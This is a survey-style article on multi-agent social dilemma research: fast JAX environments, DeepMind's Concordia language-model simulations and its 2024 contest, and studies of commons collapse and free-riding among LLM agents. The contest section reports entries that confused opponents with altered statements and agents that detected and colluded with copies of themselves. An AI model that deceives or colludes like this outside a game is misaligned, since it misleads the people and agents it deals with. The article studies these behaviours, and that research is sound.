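JAX, a Google library for numerical computing in Python, made it much easier to run the games themselves on the accelerator. A programmer writes a function that advances one game by one step. JAX can convert it into a function that advances thousands of games at once, and compile it with the learning algorithm into a single program. Observations, actions and network updates then stay in the accelerator's memory instead of moving to and from the CPU.

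Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *JaxMARL*, rebuilt a range of popular multi-agent games this way. They report that in a simple game of moving particles, a single training run was 14 times faster than with an older library, and in a simplified StarCraft battle, it was 31 times faster than in the original. The better-known speed-up of 12,500 times applies to many training runs at once.

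Such large speedups come from running many training runs at once. In their test of another algorithm, the older library took 1 hour and 10 minutes for one run, while JaxMARL completed 1,024 runs in 198 seconds on one chip. That is about 21,500 times less time per run, but a single run on its own would take longer than the average of a fifth of a second. The conference abstract for *JaxMARL* gives the figure of 12,500 without this qualification.

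Running many copies at once is still useful because reinforcement learning results can vary with the random starting point. The first Melting Pot results came from one training run per algorithm and game. When a thousand runs take a few minutes, repeating an experiment takes little extra time. Rutherford and colleagues also hoped that faster runs would lead researchers to test on more games. They cite a survey of 75 multi-agent papers in which half used only one environment and 30 per cent used two.

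JaxMARL included few social dilemmas, however. It had a version of Coins and a grid world modelled on Melting Pot's "in the Matrix" games, but not Clean Up or Commons Harvest.

### The speed of SocialJax

SocialJax filled that gap in 2025 with nine games, most of them based on Melting Pot. Guo and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They measured how many steps per second each game ran with random actions on a machine with 14 CPU cores and one A100 GPU.

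| Game | Original, 1 copy | JAX, 1 copy | JAX, 128 copies | JAX, 1,024 copies | JAX, 4,096 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12,000 | 2,000 | 260,000 | 1,400,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Commons Harvest (open) | 3,700 | 1,200 | 110,000 | 500,000 | 790,000 |
| Clean Up | 2,700 | 1,100 | 100,000 | 430,000 | 610,000 |

A single JAX copy is slower than the original in all three games, and six times slower in Coins. One small game uses too little of an accelerator's capacity, so the gain comes entirely from running many copies together. That gain levels off as the chip becomes fully used. In Clean Up, going from 1,024 copies to 4,096 raises the speed by only about 40 per cent.

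The table somewhat overstates JAX's advantage because it compares thousands of copies of a JAX game with one copy of the original. Fourteen original copies of Coins, each running at full speed on its own core, would run about 168,000 steps per second in total, which would make JAX about 20 times faster rather than 280.

For training, Guo and colleagues report that SocialJax completes a billion steps of Coins in under 3 hours. On the same machine, Melting Pot's public training code takes about 150 hours with RLlib and 1,300 with Stable-Baselines3, two standard libraries. In Clean Up, SocialJax is 50 to 140 times faster. The team estimated the older code's times by measuring its speed and extrapolating to a billion steps. They could not compare SocialJax with DeepMind's own training code because DeepMind never released it.

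JAX probably explains only part of the difference. At the speeds in the table, a billion steps of Coins take about five minutes in JAX and 23 hours in a single copy of the original environment, so simulation accounts for only a small part of the training time in both cases. The rest is spent running and updating the networks, moving data and on general overhead. SocialJax's networks also have much less to process.

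### What changed in the rewrite

SocialJax agents receive a grid of codes instead of pictures. Each kind of object has its own number, so the agents no longer have to learn to recognise an apple. Rutherford and colleagues warn that the new method copes badly with very large observations, so pictures would also have made it hard to use. In SocialJax's settings for Clean Up, each update uses 1,000 steps from 256 copies of the game with seven players each, or about 1.8 million observations. These would contain about 42 billion numbers as Melting Pot images, compared with about 217 million with one code per cell.

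Researchers could make part of this saving without JAX by shrinking the game's images. According to Guo and colleagues, all the academic entrants in the 2023 contest had already reduced Melting Pot's images to one pixel per cell.

SocialJax's maps and some of its rules also differ from Melting Pot's. In its prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 points and the cooperator loses 1, whereas in Melting Pot they get 4 and 0. Scores from the two suites are therefore not comparable, even for games with the same name.

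The background populations are a larger loss. Guo and colleagues describe no held-out co-players, and they judge agents by their returns with their training partners and by counts of cooperative acts, such as how many river tiles they cleaned. In most of their experiments, all the players share one network. They checked that separate networks learn about equally well, but this does not test how agents would perform with partners they had not trained with. Their Schelling diagrams come closest to such a test, but the diagrams describe the incentives in each game and do not score a training method.

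SocialJax does not test agents with unfamiliar co-players, so it can't detect the kind of overfitting that Melting Pot exposed in prosocial agents in 2021. Agents in SocialJax usually do better when each is rewarded for the group's total rather than its own, but the results do not show whether that advantage would hold with unfamiliar co-players.

The old bots could not run directly in the faster versions of the games because their networks take pixels as input. Someone would have to train new ones, which now takes little compute. *marl-jax* (2023) kept the test scenarios by connecting JAX learning code to the original Melting Pot, but the original games still run on CPUs. *JaxAHT* (2026), from the University of Texas at Austin and Google, shows that a fast testbed can include unfamiliar partners. It has hand-written and trained partners, and for some games partners based on records of human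 play. One of its training methods was about 5 times faster than the older version for a single run and an estimated 95 times faster for 300 runs. But its games, which include Overcooked, are fully cooperative and not social dilemmas.

### What the cheaper runs confirmed

Guo and colleagues used the faster games to repeat the experiment on social value orientation, in which each agent has a target angle between selfishness (0°) and altruism (90°). All agents in a group had the same angle. The table gives group returns.

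| Game | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0.0 | 0.1 | 50.6 | 1,060.3 | 1,410.5 |
| Commons Harvest (open) | 79.7 | 69.0 | 68.3 | 238.4 | 254.5 |
| Coins | 11.8 | 60.4 | 160.4 | 162.3 | 162.5 |

In Clean Up, selfish agents earned almost nothing and altruistic ones did far better, as McKee and colleagues had found in 2020. This is one of the better-supported results from these games because a new team reproduced it with new code, another learning algorithm and a different map.

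The sweep also bears on whether the best mixed groups of 2020 succeeded because of their diversity or because of a strong average concern for others. In SocialJax, a uniform group at 67.5° earned over 1,000 in Clean Up, so strong concern for others is enough to get the river cleaned without diversity. Whether diversity helps further is still unknown, because Guo and colleagues did not train mixed groups.

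On all three maps of Commons Harvest, groups with angles of 22.5° and 45° earned slightly less than selfish ones, although the paper says that returns rise with the angle. The team chose the strength of the preference that worked best at 90° and used it for every other angle, so moderate agents may have done worse than they could have. The table also doesn't show how much results varied between runs, although the main advantage of the new method is that it makes runs easier to repeat.

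A second experiment did report this variation. Each agent kept a fraction $s$ of its own reward and divided the rest equally among the other players:

$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

With seven players and $s = 0.4$, an agent gives a tenth of its reward to each of the others, and so values their apples a quarter as much as its own. In Clean Up, this raised the group's return from 0 to 1,260 (± 87). At $s = 0.25$, where others' apples count half as much as one's own, the return was 1,780 (± 340). When everyone's apples counted equally, it fell to 970 (± 90). The drop is consistent with the lazy agent problem. On the open map of Commons Harvest, the quarter weight had little effect, raising the group's return only from 67 to 70. The return there was highest, at 420 (± 35), when rewards were fully shared.

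### Whether cost explains the move to language models

The timing makes cost a weak explanation for why the first researchers moved to language models. In December 2023, a month after JaxMARL appeared, several of Melting Pot's creators at DeepMind released Concordia, a software library for simulations with language-model agents. They had been training agents for a billion steps for years and had the machines to continue. Cost is a more plausible reason for university groups, who had no comparably fast version of Clean Up until SocialJax in 2025. But in October 2026, Guo and colleagues followed SocialJax with OpenSocialJax, which extends Clean Up and Commons Harvest and tests only language models.

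Language models are also far more expensive per decision. OpenSocialJax queries a model separately for each of five agents at every step. A test has three episodes, each with five trials of up to 400 steps, so testing one model can take up to 30,000 queries per game. Each query contains the rules, the agent's notes and a description of its surroundings, and the published example from Clean Up is more than 2,000 words long. The input for one model in that game can therefore exceed 60 million words. Guo and colleagues do not publish what this cost. SocialJax trains two agents on a billion steps of Coins in 3 hours, which works out to 30,000 decisions in about a sixth of a second, including the time spent learning.

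The language model needs far fewer decisions in total because it is already trained. Training a network for a billion steps of seven-player Clean Up takes 7 billion decisions before testing can begin. Once trained, a small network can play any number of test episodes with little computation, while a language model's computation per episode stays high. The final evaluation of the 2023 contest ran 80 episodes in each of 51 scenarios. If each episode lasted 1,000 steps, a language model queried at every step would need more than 4 million queries for each focal player.

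## 2023 to 2025: the same researchers turn to language-model agents

In December 2023, DeepMind released Concordia, a library that simulates a world in text and has pretrained language models play the characters. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) introduced it. Five of the paper's ten authors (Joel Leibo, Alexander Vezhnevets, John Agapiou, Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán and Jayd Matyas) were also among the ten people who wrote the first Melting Pot paper. In their report on the 2023 contest, Trivedi and colleagues announced that a contest for language-model agents, based on Concordia, would follow a year later. The same five people helped organise the Concordia contest.

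### How Concordia works

Concordia takes its structure from tabletop role-playing games, where players say in ordinary words what their characters try to do and a game master decides what happens. Concordia uses a language model for both jobs.

An agent consists of a memory and a set of components. The memory stores short texts, and the program retrieves the ones most relevant to the current question. Each component is code that keeps one part of the agent's state up to date, such as its plans or its opinion of another character, usually by retrieving memories and having the language model summarise them. A typical agent has components for three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? The last question comes from James March and Johan Olsen, who studied how people behave in organisations.

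In symbols, an agent works by sampling text twice:

$$z^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(z_t, m_t)), \qquad a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(z_t))$$

Here $p$ is the language model, $m_t$ is the agent's memory and $z_t$ is the current text of all its components. The functions $f^i$ and $f^a$ are code that arranges this material into a prompt. In the first step the model writes new text for component $i$, and in the second it writes the agent's action. Neither step changes the model's weights, so an agent can adapt only through its memory.

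The game master treats each action as an attempt and writes an event statement that establishes what happened. For quantities that must stay exact, such as each character's money, the designer can define grounded variables, which the program stores and the game master updates.

Suppose a merchant called Ben has offered Ana ten apples at 2 coins each, and Ana has 30 coins. Her turn in this invented example goes as follows:

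1. The game master describes to Ana what she can see and hear, including Ben's offer, and the program adds this to her memory.
2. Her components update. One of them retrieves a memory that Ben sold her bruised fruit last week.
3. The language model reads the components' text and writes her action: she accepts the price if Ben promises to replace any bruised apples.
4. The game master checks that Ana can afford the apples. It has Ben's reply from his own agent, which agrees, and writes an event statement recording the sale and the promise.
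5. The program lowers Ana's money to 10 coins and raises Ben's by 20.
6. Both agents receive a description of the event, which goes into their memories.

Agents in Concordia can make promises without any special programming, whereas Clean Up has no action for making one. A promise in Concordia affects what happens later only as long as the agents and the game master remember it and take it into account.

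*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of Concordia in which the game master is itself a set of interchangeable components. Designers can limit the game master's freedom by writing the most important rules as ordinary code and leaving the rest to the language model. Players can act in turn, all at once or whenever they like.

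### The 2024 contest

The Concordia contest ran at NeurIPS in the autumn of 2024. It attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, by Chandler Smith and colleagues, describes its five games:

| Game | Situation |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then choose, in a series of prisoner's dilemmas, Chicken games and Stag Hunts |
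| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to meet, and a pub may be closed without warning |
| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike; a large enough strike raises everyone's wages, but strikers lose their pay |
| State Formation | Village elders negotiate an alliance against raiders and need support for it at home |

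The strike is a public-goods problem, like Clean Up.

Hand-written rules for four known games had won in 2023, and the 2024 organisers made that approach much harder. Each team submitted one agent for all the games, and it had to play characters whose life histories the team did not know in advance. The final test used 14 held-out scenarios, which changed the time, the place and the number of players. Every entry ran on the same language model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so teams competed only on the code and prompts around it.

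The organisers kept Melting Pot's resident mode, in which agents from one entry form the majority, and its visitor mode, in which they form the minority. The background players included naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators. Most groups of background players offered a chance to cooperate, but the organisers added some that did not, to see whether agents would notice.

A language model scored each outcome from the game master's account. The contest report is inconsistent about what the scores measured. Its general protocol uses the proportion of players who cooperate, but its description of the contest refers to each agent's own returns. If the scores measured returns, the ranking again depended on the organisers choosing games that reward only cooperation. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the test scenarios offered several opportunities to exploit irrational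 behaviour. One entrant described an agent that repeated other players' stated intentions in altered form to confuse them.

Two teams also brought back private recognition. One gave its agent a way to detect copies of itself, and the other wrote an agent that looked for likely colluders and changed strategy when it found them. These agents finished 20th and 23rd in a ranking of 26 that included a baseline. Recognising teammates had helped the 2023 winner, so this is some evidence that the new format made the trick less useful, but two weak entries are not enough to establish that.

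### Results

The average agent scored 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible result in each scenario and 1 is the highest. In one scenario the average approached 0.9, but in most it was below 0.5.

The baseline was a "rational agent" supplied by the organisers. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, 15 of the 25 entries beat the best baseline. Smith and colleagues found that only five did so by a statistically clear margin.

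The organisers ranked the entries with Elo, a rating system from chess that turns wins and losses into a single number. The top five then played each other and the baseline in a final round.

| Agent | Elo, first round | Elo, final round |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal (winner) | 1564 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |
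| Megamind | 1588 | 1433 |

The first-round order means little. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 26 points, the gap between first and fifth place, means the leader would be expected to win about 54 per cent of comparisons with the fifth-placed entry. The eventual winner's place in that round ranged from 2nd to 13th when the organisers used other methods to count the same results. In the final round, it came first under all four methods.

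The winning agent looked for common ground with the other players while keeping track of its own expected profit. The third-place agent gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the action with the lowest score. Another agent, Megamind, chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. It led the first round but came last in the final, though it placed fourth under the three other counting methods. Its drop in rank is a reason to test agents with more than one set of partners.

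Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they expected it to require. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower on scenarios labelled with persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The last, which the report also calls norm enforcement, means recognising and sanctioning players who do not cooperate. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, and the worst agents were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

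These labels are a rough guide to what went wrong. Both games that required agents to discourage antisocial behaviour also required persuasion and calculation, so a low score there could reflect a failure at any of the three. The agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, which was small even in 2024 and sometimes produced irrelevant text. Contestants complained that agents said one thing and then did another. Several teams also reported much higher scores in development than in the final test, which suggests that they had overfitted to the public scenarios. The results are therefore poor evidence of what language models in general can do, since they come from one weak model in a variety of wrappers.

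### What changed from Melting Pot

| | Melting Pot contest, 2023 | Concordia contest, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed motives | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out co-players | Yes | Yes |
| Resident and visitor modes | Yes | Yes |
| New settings in the final test | No | Yes |
| Actions | Steps, turns and beams | Anything an agent can put into words |
| Preparation | Training from reward, or hand-written rules | Code and prompts around a fixed model |
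| Who applies the rules | A fixed program | A language model, with some fixed code |
| Who keeps score | The same program | A language model |

Held-out co-player evaluation, shown in the top half of the table, is the part of Melting Pot that carried over best to language-model agents. It needs only a game and a supply of unfamiliar partners, which can be small networks or language models.

Concordia agents do not have to learn to walk, aim or recognise an apple. This removes an ambiguity, because a low score in Clean Up can mean either that an agent is selfish or that it never learned to clean. But an agent that only has to write "I clean the river" also avoids a difficulty worth studying, since the 2017 experiments found that how much agents cooperated depended on how hard cooperation was to carry out.

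In exchange, researchers can study bargaining, promises, reputations and norms that players state in words.

The new method also has weaknesses that the grid worlds did not, the first of which is game-master error. In Commons Harvest, the code ensures that an empty patch never regrows. In Concordia, a game master that fails to apply a rule, or lets a character spend the same money twice, changes the payoffs, and the game may no longer be a dilemma. The risk grows when several turns run at once, because the resulting events can contradict one another. Grounded variables and hard-coded rules help, but they limit the open-endedness that made Concordia attractive.

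A second weakness is that small changes in a prompt's wording can alter what a language model does, so a difference between two agents may come from phrasing rather than social skill. The contest used one model for the final ranking, but contestants reported that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which disrupted their comparisons.

Contamination is harder to remove. Language models are trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma, and often about the experiments that researchers want to reproduce, so an agent may cooperate because it recognises the textbook case. Moving the story to another town or century does not help much if the structure stays recognisable, and Reality Show consists entirely of textbook games. Agents trained from scratch in the grid worlds still have the advantage of not having been trained on such text.

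Finally, a language model can be a lenient judge. Smith and colleagues also had one summarise how agents behaved. In one published case, a merchant says she paid two coins for each apple, offers them at one and a half, and then comes down to one and a quarter. If she was telling the truth, she would lose three-quarters of a coin on each apple at that price, but the summary praises her patience and a "pragmatic agreement".

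### The reasons the researchers give

In NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest*, the organisers justified the new contest by pointing to the rapid development of language models and the expected spread of personal agents built on them, whose ability to cooperate would soon be critically important. This answers a weakness in the 2020 case for the games. That case assumed without much argument that agents trained from scratch would resemble the systems people deploy, but by 2024 the deployed systems were language models.

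In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues make the same point about AI safety. They argue that the most powerful systems came from imitating human language, not from reinforcement learning, so older worries about badly specified rewards need revising. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. Writing a reward for this is hard, but a language model can already identify which object somebody is likely to want back.

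Their claim about reinforcement learning soon became outdated, because from early 2025 AI companies used the method heavily to improve language models' reasoning. But this work starts with a model already trained on a great deal of human text, so it is not a return to the grid-world agents that learned from scratch.

The other stated reason is to study people. Leibo and colleagues want to explain appropriateness, the shared sense of how to behave in a given role and situation. In their theory, people mostly act by completing patterns they have absorbed from their culture, much as a language model continues a text, and approval and disapproval from others keep norms in place. Appropriateness often supports cooperation, as when people take turns or don't drop litter on an empty beach, but it can also sustain injustice. In their 2024 paper, they mention slavery and evidence that women do more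 than their share of unrewarding tasks at work.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with theories in which people maximise a reward. In such theories the modeller has to choose the numbers, usually with little evidence to guide the choice, and small changes in their order can transform the results. Its examples include the inequity-averse agents of 2018 and the social value orientation agents of 2020, both of which Leibo had worked on. Concordia's agents need no reward because they act from their identity and memories.

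The criticism of hand-picked rewards is fair, and earlier critics had made it too. The claim that pattern completion is the simpler theory is less convincing. A language model replaces the two main settings of the inequity-aversion model with billions of weights and a training set that nobody can summarise, so the assumptions remain but are much harder to inspect. Leibo and colleagues also accept a limitation. Agents that start with a culture are less useful for explaining where culture came from, and the grid worlds were built to study how cooperation arises among agents that have none.

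The explanation from cost is an inference, and so is the idea that the team lost faith in Melting Pot after the 2023 contest. Concordia appeared in the same month as the contest's closing session, so work on it must have begun before the results were in.

### Reinforcement learning continued

Language models displaced Melting Pot as its authors' main testbed more clearly than they displaced deep multi-agent reinforcement learning as a whole. DeepMind researchers published the pool-sharing planner and the reputation model of Clean Up in 2025, and SocialJax appeared in the same year. Cashin-Garbutt (2025) introduces *Deep RL and the future of AI*, an interview with Jakob Foerster, who led the work on LOLA, by describing a "revolution of scale" in reinforcement learning that has opened up new multi-agent questions.

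Some researchers use both methods. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) compares reinforcement learners with Concordia agents in simulated economies under different systems of government. Concordia also has users outside DeepMind. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) announces a tool for running its simulations without writing code. The university published the exact version of Concordia it used for its results, including two small corrections to the game master, because anyone repeating the simulations needs the same game master as well as the same agents.

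## 2024 to 2026: commons collapse and free-riding among language-model agents

Concordia's stories are too open-ended to show whether language-model agents repeat what the grid-world learners did. Other researchers used simpler games, in which a language model picks a number or an action each round and a fixed program calculates the payoffs. Several of the grid-world outcomes recurred in these games: shared resources collapsed, agents free-rode on one another, and punishment helped some groups and ruined others.

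Language models can free-ride for different reasons than grid-world agents do. A grid-world agent free-rides because free-riding brought it reward over millions of steps. A language model starts with tendencies formed by training on human text and by later tuning, and in the experiments below its weights do not change during play. The payoffs can affect its choices only if its input describes them and it uses that information.

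### Collapse of a shared fishery

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. In its main version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The program then announces the catches, and the agents discuss them in ordinary language. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but the lake dies if the stock falls below 5. A run lasts 12 months. With $h(t)$ tons in the lake, the most the group can take without shrinking the stock is

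$$f(t) = \max\{x : 2\,(h(t)-x) \ge h(t)\}$$

This is half the stock, or 10 tons each when the lake is full. If each agent takes only 2 tons more, or 12 tons a month, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, and the third catch empties the lake. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. All five agents run on copies of one model, as *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes, so the test is a form of self-play.

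GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 study, kept the resource from running out for all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 per cent. Eight weaker models never did, and most of them used up the resource in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues attribute the collapses to poor foresight. When each model chose a harvest on its own, none picked a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time, and the models that did best on this test also lasted longest in the game. Without discussion, the four best models overused the resource by 22 per cent more.

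Another remedy added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than $f(t)$. The team calls this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" It lengthened survival by four months on average. But the sentence includes the value of $f(t)$, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the moral reasoning from the effect of knowing the correct limit.

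The agents trained by Perolat and colleagues depleted their commons only once they became good at harvesting. In GovSim, by contrast, the least capable models failed first. They could read in their prompt how the resource grows back, but failed to work out what this implied. Conflicting interests also mattered in GovSim. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined a group of four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent.

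The 2024 scores are now out of date. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a modified fishery with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In an average of 72.5 per cent of runs across the eight models, the lake lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent still fishing. This result is only loosely comparable with the 2024 figures, which include the pasture and river versions that models found harder. Rehm's agents also each need 7 units of fish a round and drop out if their catch and savings cannot cover it.

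Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs, which the game enforced if a majority approved. With laws, 85 per cent of runs lasted to the end. The share of runs in which no agent starved rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent, but this difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.211).

The newer models did much worse under scarcity. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrinks until it can sustainably yield only 28 units a round, while five agents need 35, so the group must either build up savings or lose a member. Only 20 per cent of runs lasted without laws and 25 per cent with them, and at least one agent starved in nearly all of the runs that lasted.

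The grid-world learners had restored their commons by removing rivals from the game. Rehm's agents often proposed expulsions but rarely approved them. Laws whose preview named someone for expulsion made up 16.9 per cent of proposals across the three versions, and 1.6 per cent of those laws passed. In a controlled test, Rehm had agents vote on different forms of one expulsion law. It won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named a member who would leave at once, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. When the group started with 100 units in its treasury, agents almost stopped proposing expulsions, and the share of runs without starvation rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent.

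### Free-riding by reasoning and by instruction

The best-known result on public goods concerns reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot, which grows by 60 per cent and is then shared equally. Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group without sanctions and a group with them. Members of the group with sanctions get 20 extra tokens, which they can keep or use to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gives another member 1 token or takes 3 away.

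The next table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment with the same design. Free-riders are players who contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | close to 0% in final rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
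| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The four non-reasoning models all contributed more on average than any of the reasoning models. They reached these levels differently from people, who gave out 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished.

The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* overstates the evidence. The reasoning models differ from the ordinary ones in many ways besides reasoning, and o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each had only one run. o3-mini contributed more on average at higher effort, although its high-effort run also had the most free-riders. The models' stated reasons are more informative. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. A selfish grid-world learner ends up doing the same, but only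 after long experience of what earns reward. o1-mini inferred it from the rules, or perhaps recognised the textbook case, since the prompt calls the game a public goods game.

By 2026, the divide between reasoning and ordinary models had become less clear. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four single-round dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. The recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and less often in the public-goods game. But the prompt told every model to maximise its own points, which in a single-round prisoner's dilemma means defecting. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had deliberately given their models no goal. The *CoopEval* result is therefore stronger evidence that recent models can correctly follow a selfish instruction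 than of how they behave without one.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues, including Joel Leibo (2026), instructed Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three repeated dilemmas, some with a collective attitude and some with a selfish one. The same model then turned each strategy into code. Because the code ran without querying the model again, the team could test groups of up to 256 players. Welfare generally fell as the selfish share grew, but the models differed. In the public-goods game, groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies still did well, while groups with a majority of GPT's selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result.

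The team then simulated 512 users who copy the model and attitude of users who earn more. The table gives the share of users with a collective attitude at the end, followed by welfare on a scale from 0 per cent (the worst possible outcome) to 100 per cent (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40%, welfare 65% | 11%, welfare 4% |
| Collective risk | 18%, welfare 57% | 9%, welfare 23% |
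| Common-pool resource | 56%, welfare 91% | 19%, welfare 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them happen to consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them. In the public-goods game, small groups also have an advantage because givers get back more of what they give. A player gives up 1 point, which the game doubles and divides among everyone, so the giver gets back half a point in a group of 4 but only 1/32 of a point in a group of 64.

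This simulation comes closest to the original cause. The models do not learn, but payoffs determine which of their strategies spread, much as reward determines which actions a grid-world agent repeats. The outcome also agrees with the 2018 experiment of Wang, Hughes and colleagues, which produced little cooperation when randomly matched agents were selected on their individual scores.

### Contributing regardless of the stakes

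Other language models have the opposite problem and contribute when nobody can gain from it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a game devised to study climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each and give 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys what everyone has left with probability $p$.

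Each player is sure to keep 20 if everyone gives a fair share of 20, and can expect $40(1-p)$ if nobody gives anything. These payoffs are equal at a risk of $p = 0.5$, so a group maximizes its expected payoff by giving nothing when the risk is lower and meeting the target exactly when it is higher. In an earlier experiment with people, half the groups reached the target at 90 per cent risk and none did at 10 per cent.

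Four of the five models gave about 20 units at every risk level above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, gave far more than its share. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, where contributing lowers the giver's payoff and helps nobody. The zero-risk test is the most useful because a strong dislike of risk could explain giving 20 units at low risk, but it couldn't explain giving at zero risk.

The team also grouped one model with five scripted partners. If the partners never give, the group cannot reach 120, and if they always give 4, the group reaches it without the model. The best response in both cases is to give nothing, but no model consistently did so. An agent that does not know its partners are scripted might reasonably give early on to see how they react, so the table counts only what models gave after the outcome was settled.

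| Model | Given at zero risk | At zero risk, with a selfish goal stated | After the outcome was settled, partners never give | After the outcome was settled, partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

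Qwen and Grok kept contributing large amounts after doing so had become pointless. Arithmetic errors may explain some of this, because the prompt lists past contributions but not the running total.

Stating the goal changed what most models did at zero risk, but it made only GPT-5.6 Luna respond to the size of the risk. With the goal stated, Luna gave 7.7 units at 10 per cent risk and 20.1 at 90 per cent, while Claude and Gemini gave about 20 at both. When asked separately which strategy had the higher expected payoff, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly, but they did not act on this in the game.

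The models did respond to their partners in simpler ways. For four of the five, the type of scripted partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in what they gave, and risk explained very little. In groups that mixed models, most gave less as the number of overpaying Grok agents grew. Qwen instead gave 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but only 11 of 30 groups did when a Qwen agent replaced one of the Gemini agents. Prosocial reinforcement learners had shown a similar weakness in Melting Pot, where they scored well with familiar partners but not with strangers.

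Reciprocity worked among the grid-world learners because it changed which behaviour earned reward. In the experiments of Eccles and colleagues, a selfish agent learned to clean the river because imitators matched its behaviour. The same kind of learner, playing repeatedly with five partners who never give, would lose reward with each contribution and should eventually stop. Language models do not get this repeated practice. Huynh and colleagues hypothesise that an equal split may be an obvious default for them, or that post-training encourages them to do their share.

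### The missing decline, and punishment that backfires

In repeated public-goods games, people typically start by contributing about half of what they have and end at about 15 per cent. Bin Tareaf compared eleven small open-weight models with human results and found that contributions fell over the game in one model, rose in seven and did not change in three. Under a simple formula for a player who contributes when others do, contributions fell from 48 to 7 per cent, close to the human pattern. Under a basic reward-learning formula, they barely fell, so the lack of decline in most of the language models does not by itself show that they fail to learn from reward.

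The option to pay to punish other players lowered final contributions in four of the nine language models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, in one case by 53 per cent of the endowment. Among people, this option usually raises contributions. Across eleven models, those that spent more on punishment tended to show larger falls (a rank correlation of −0.84). The two that never punished did not change their contributions.

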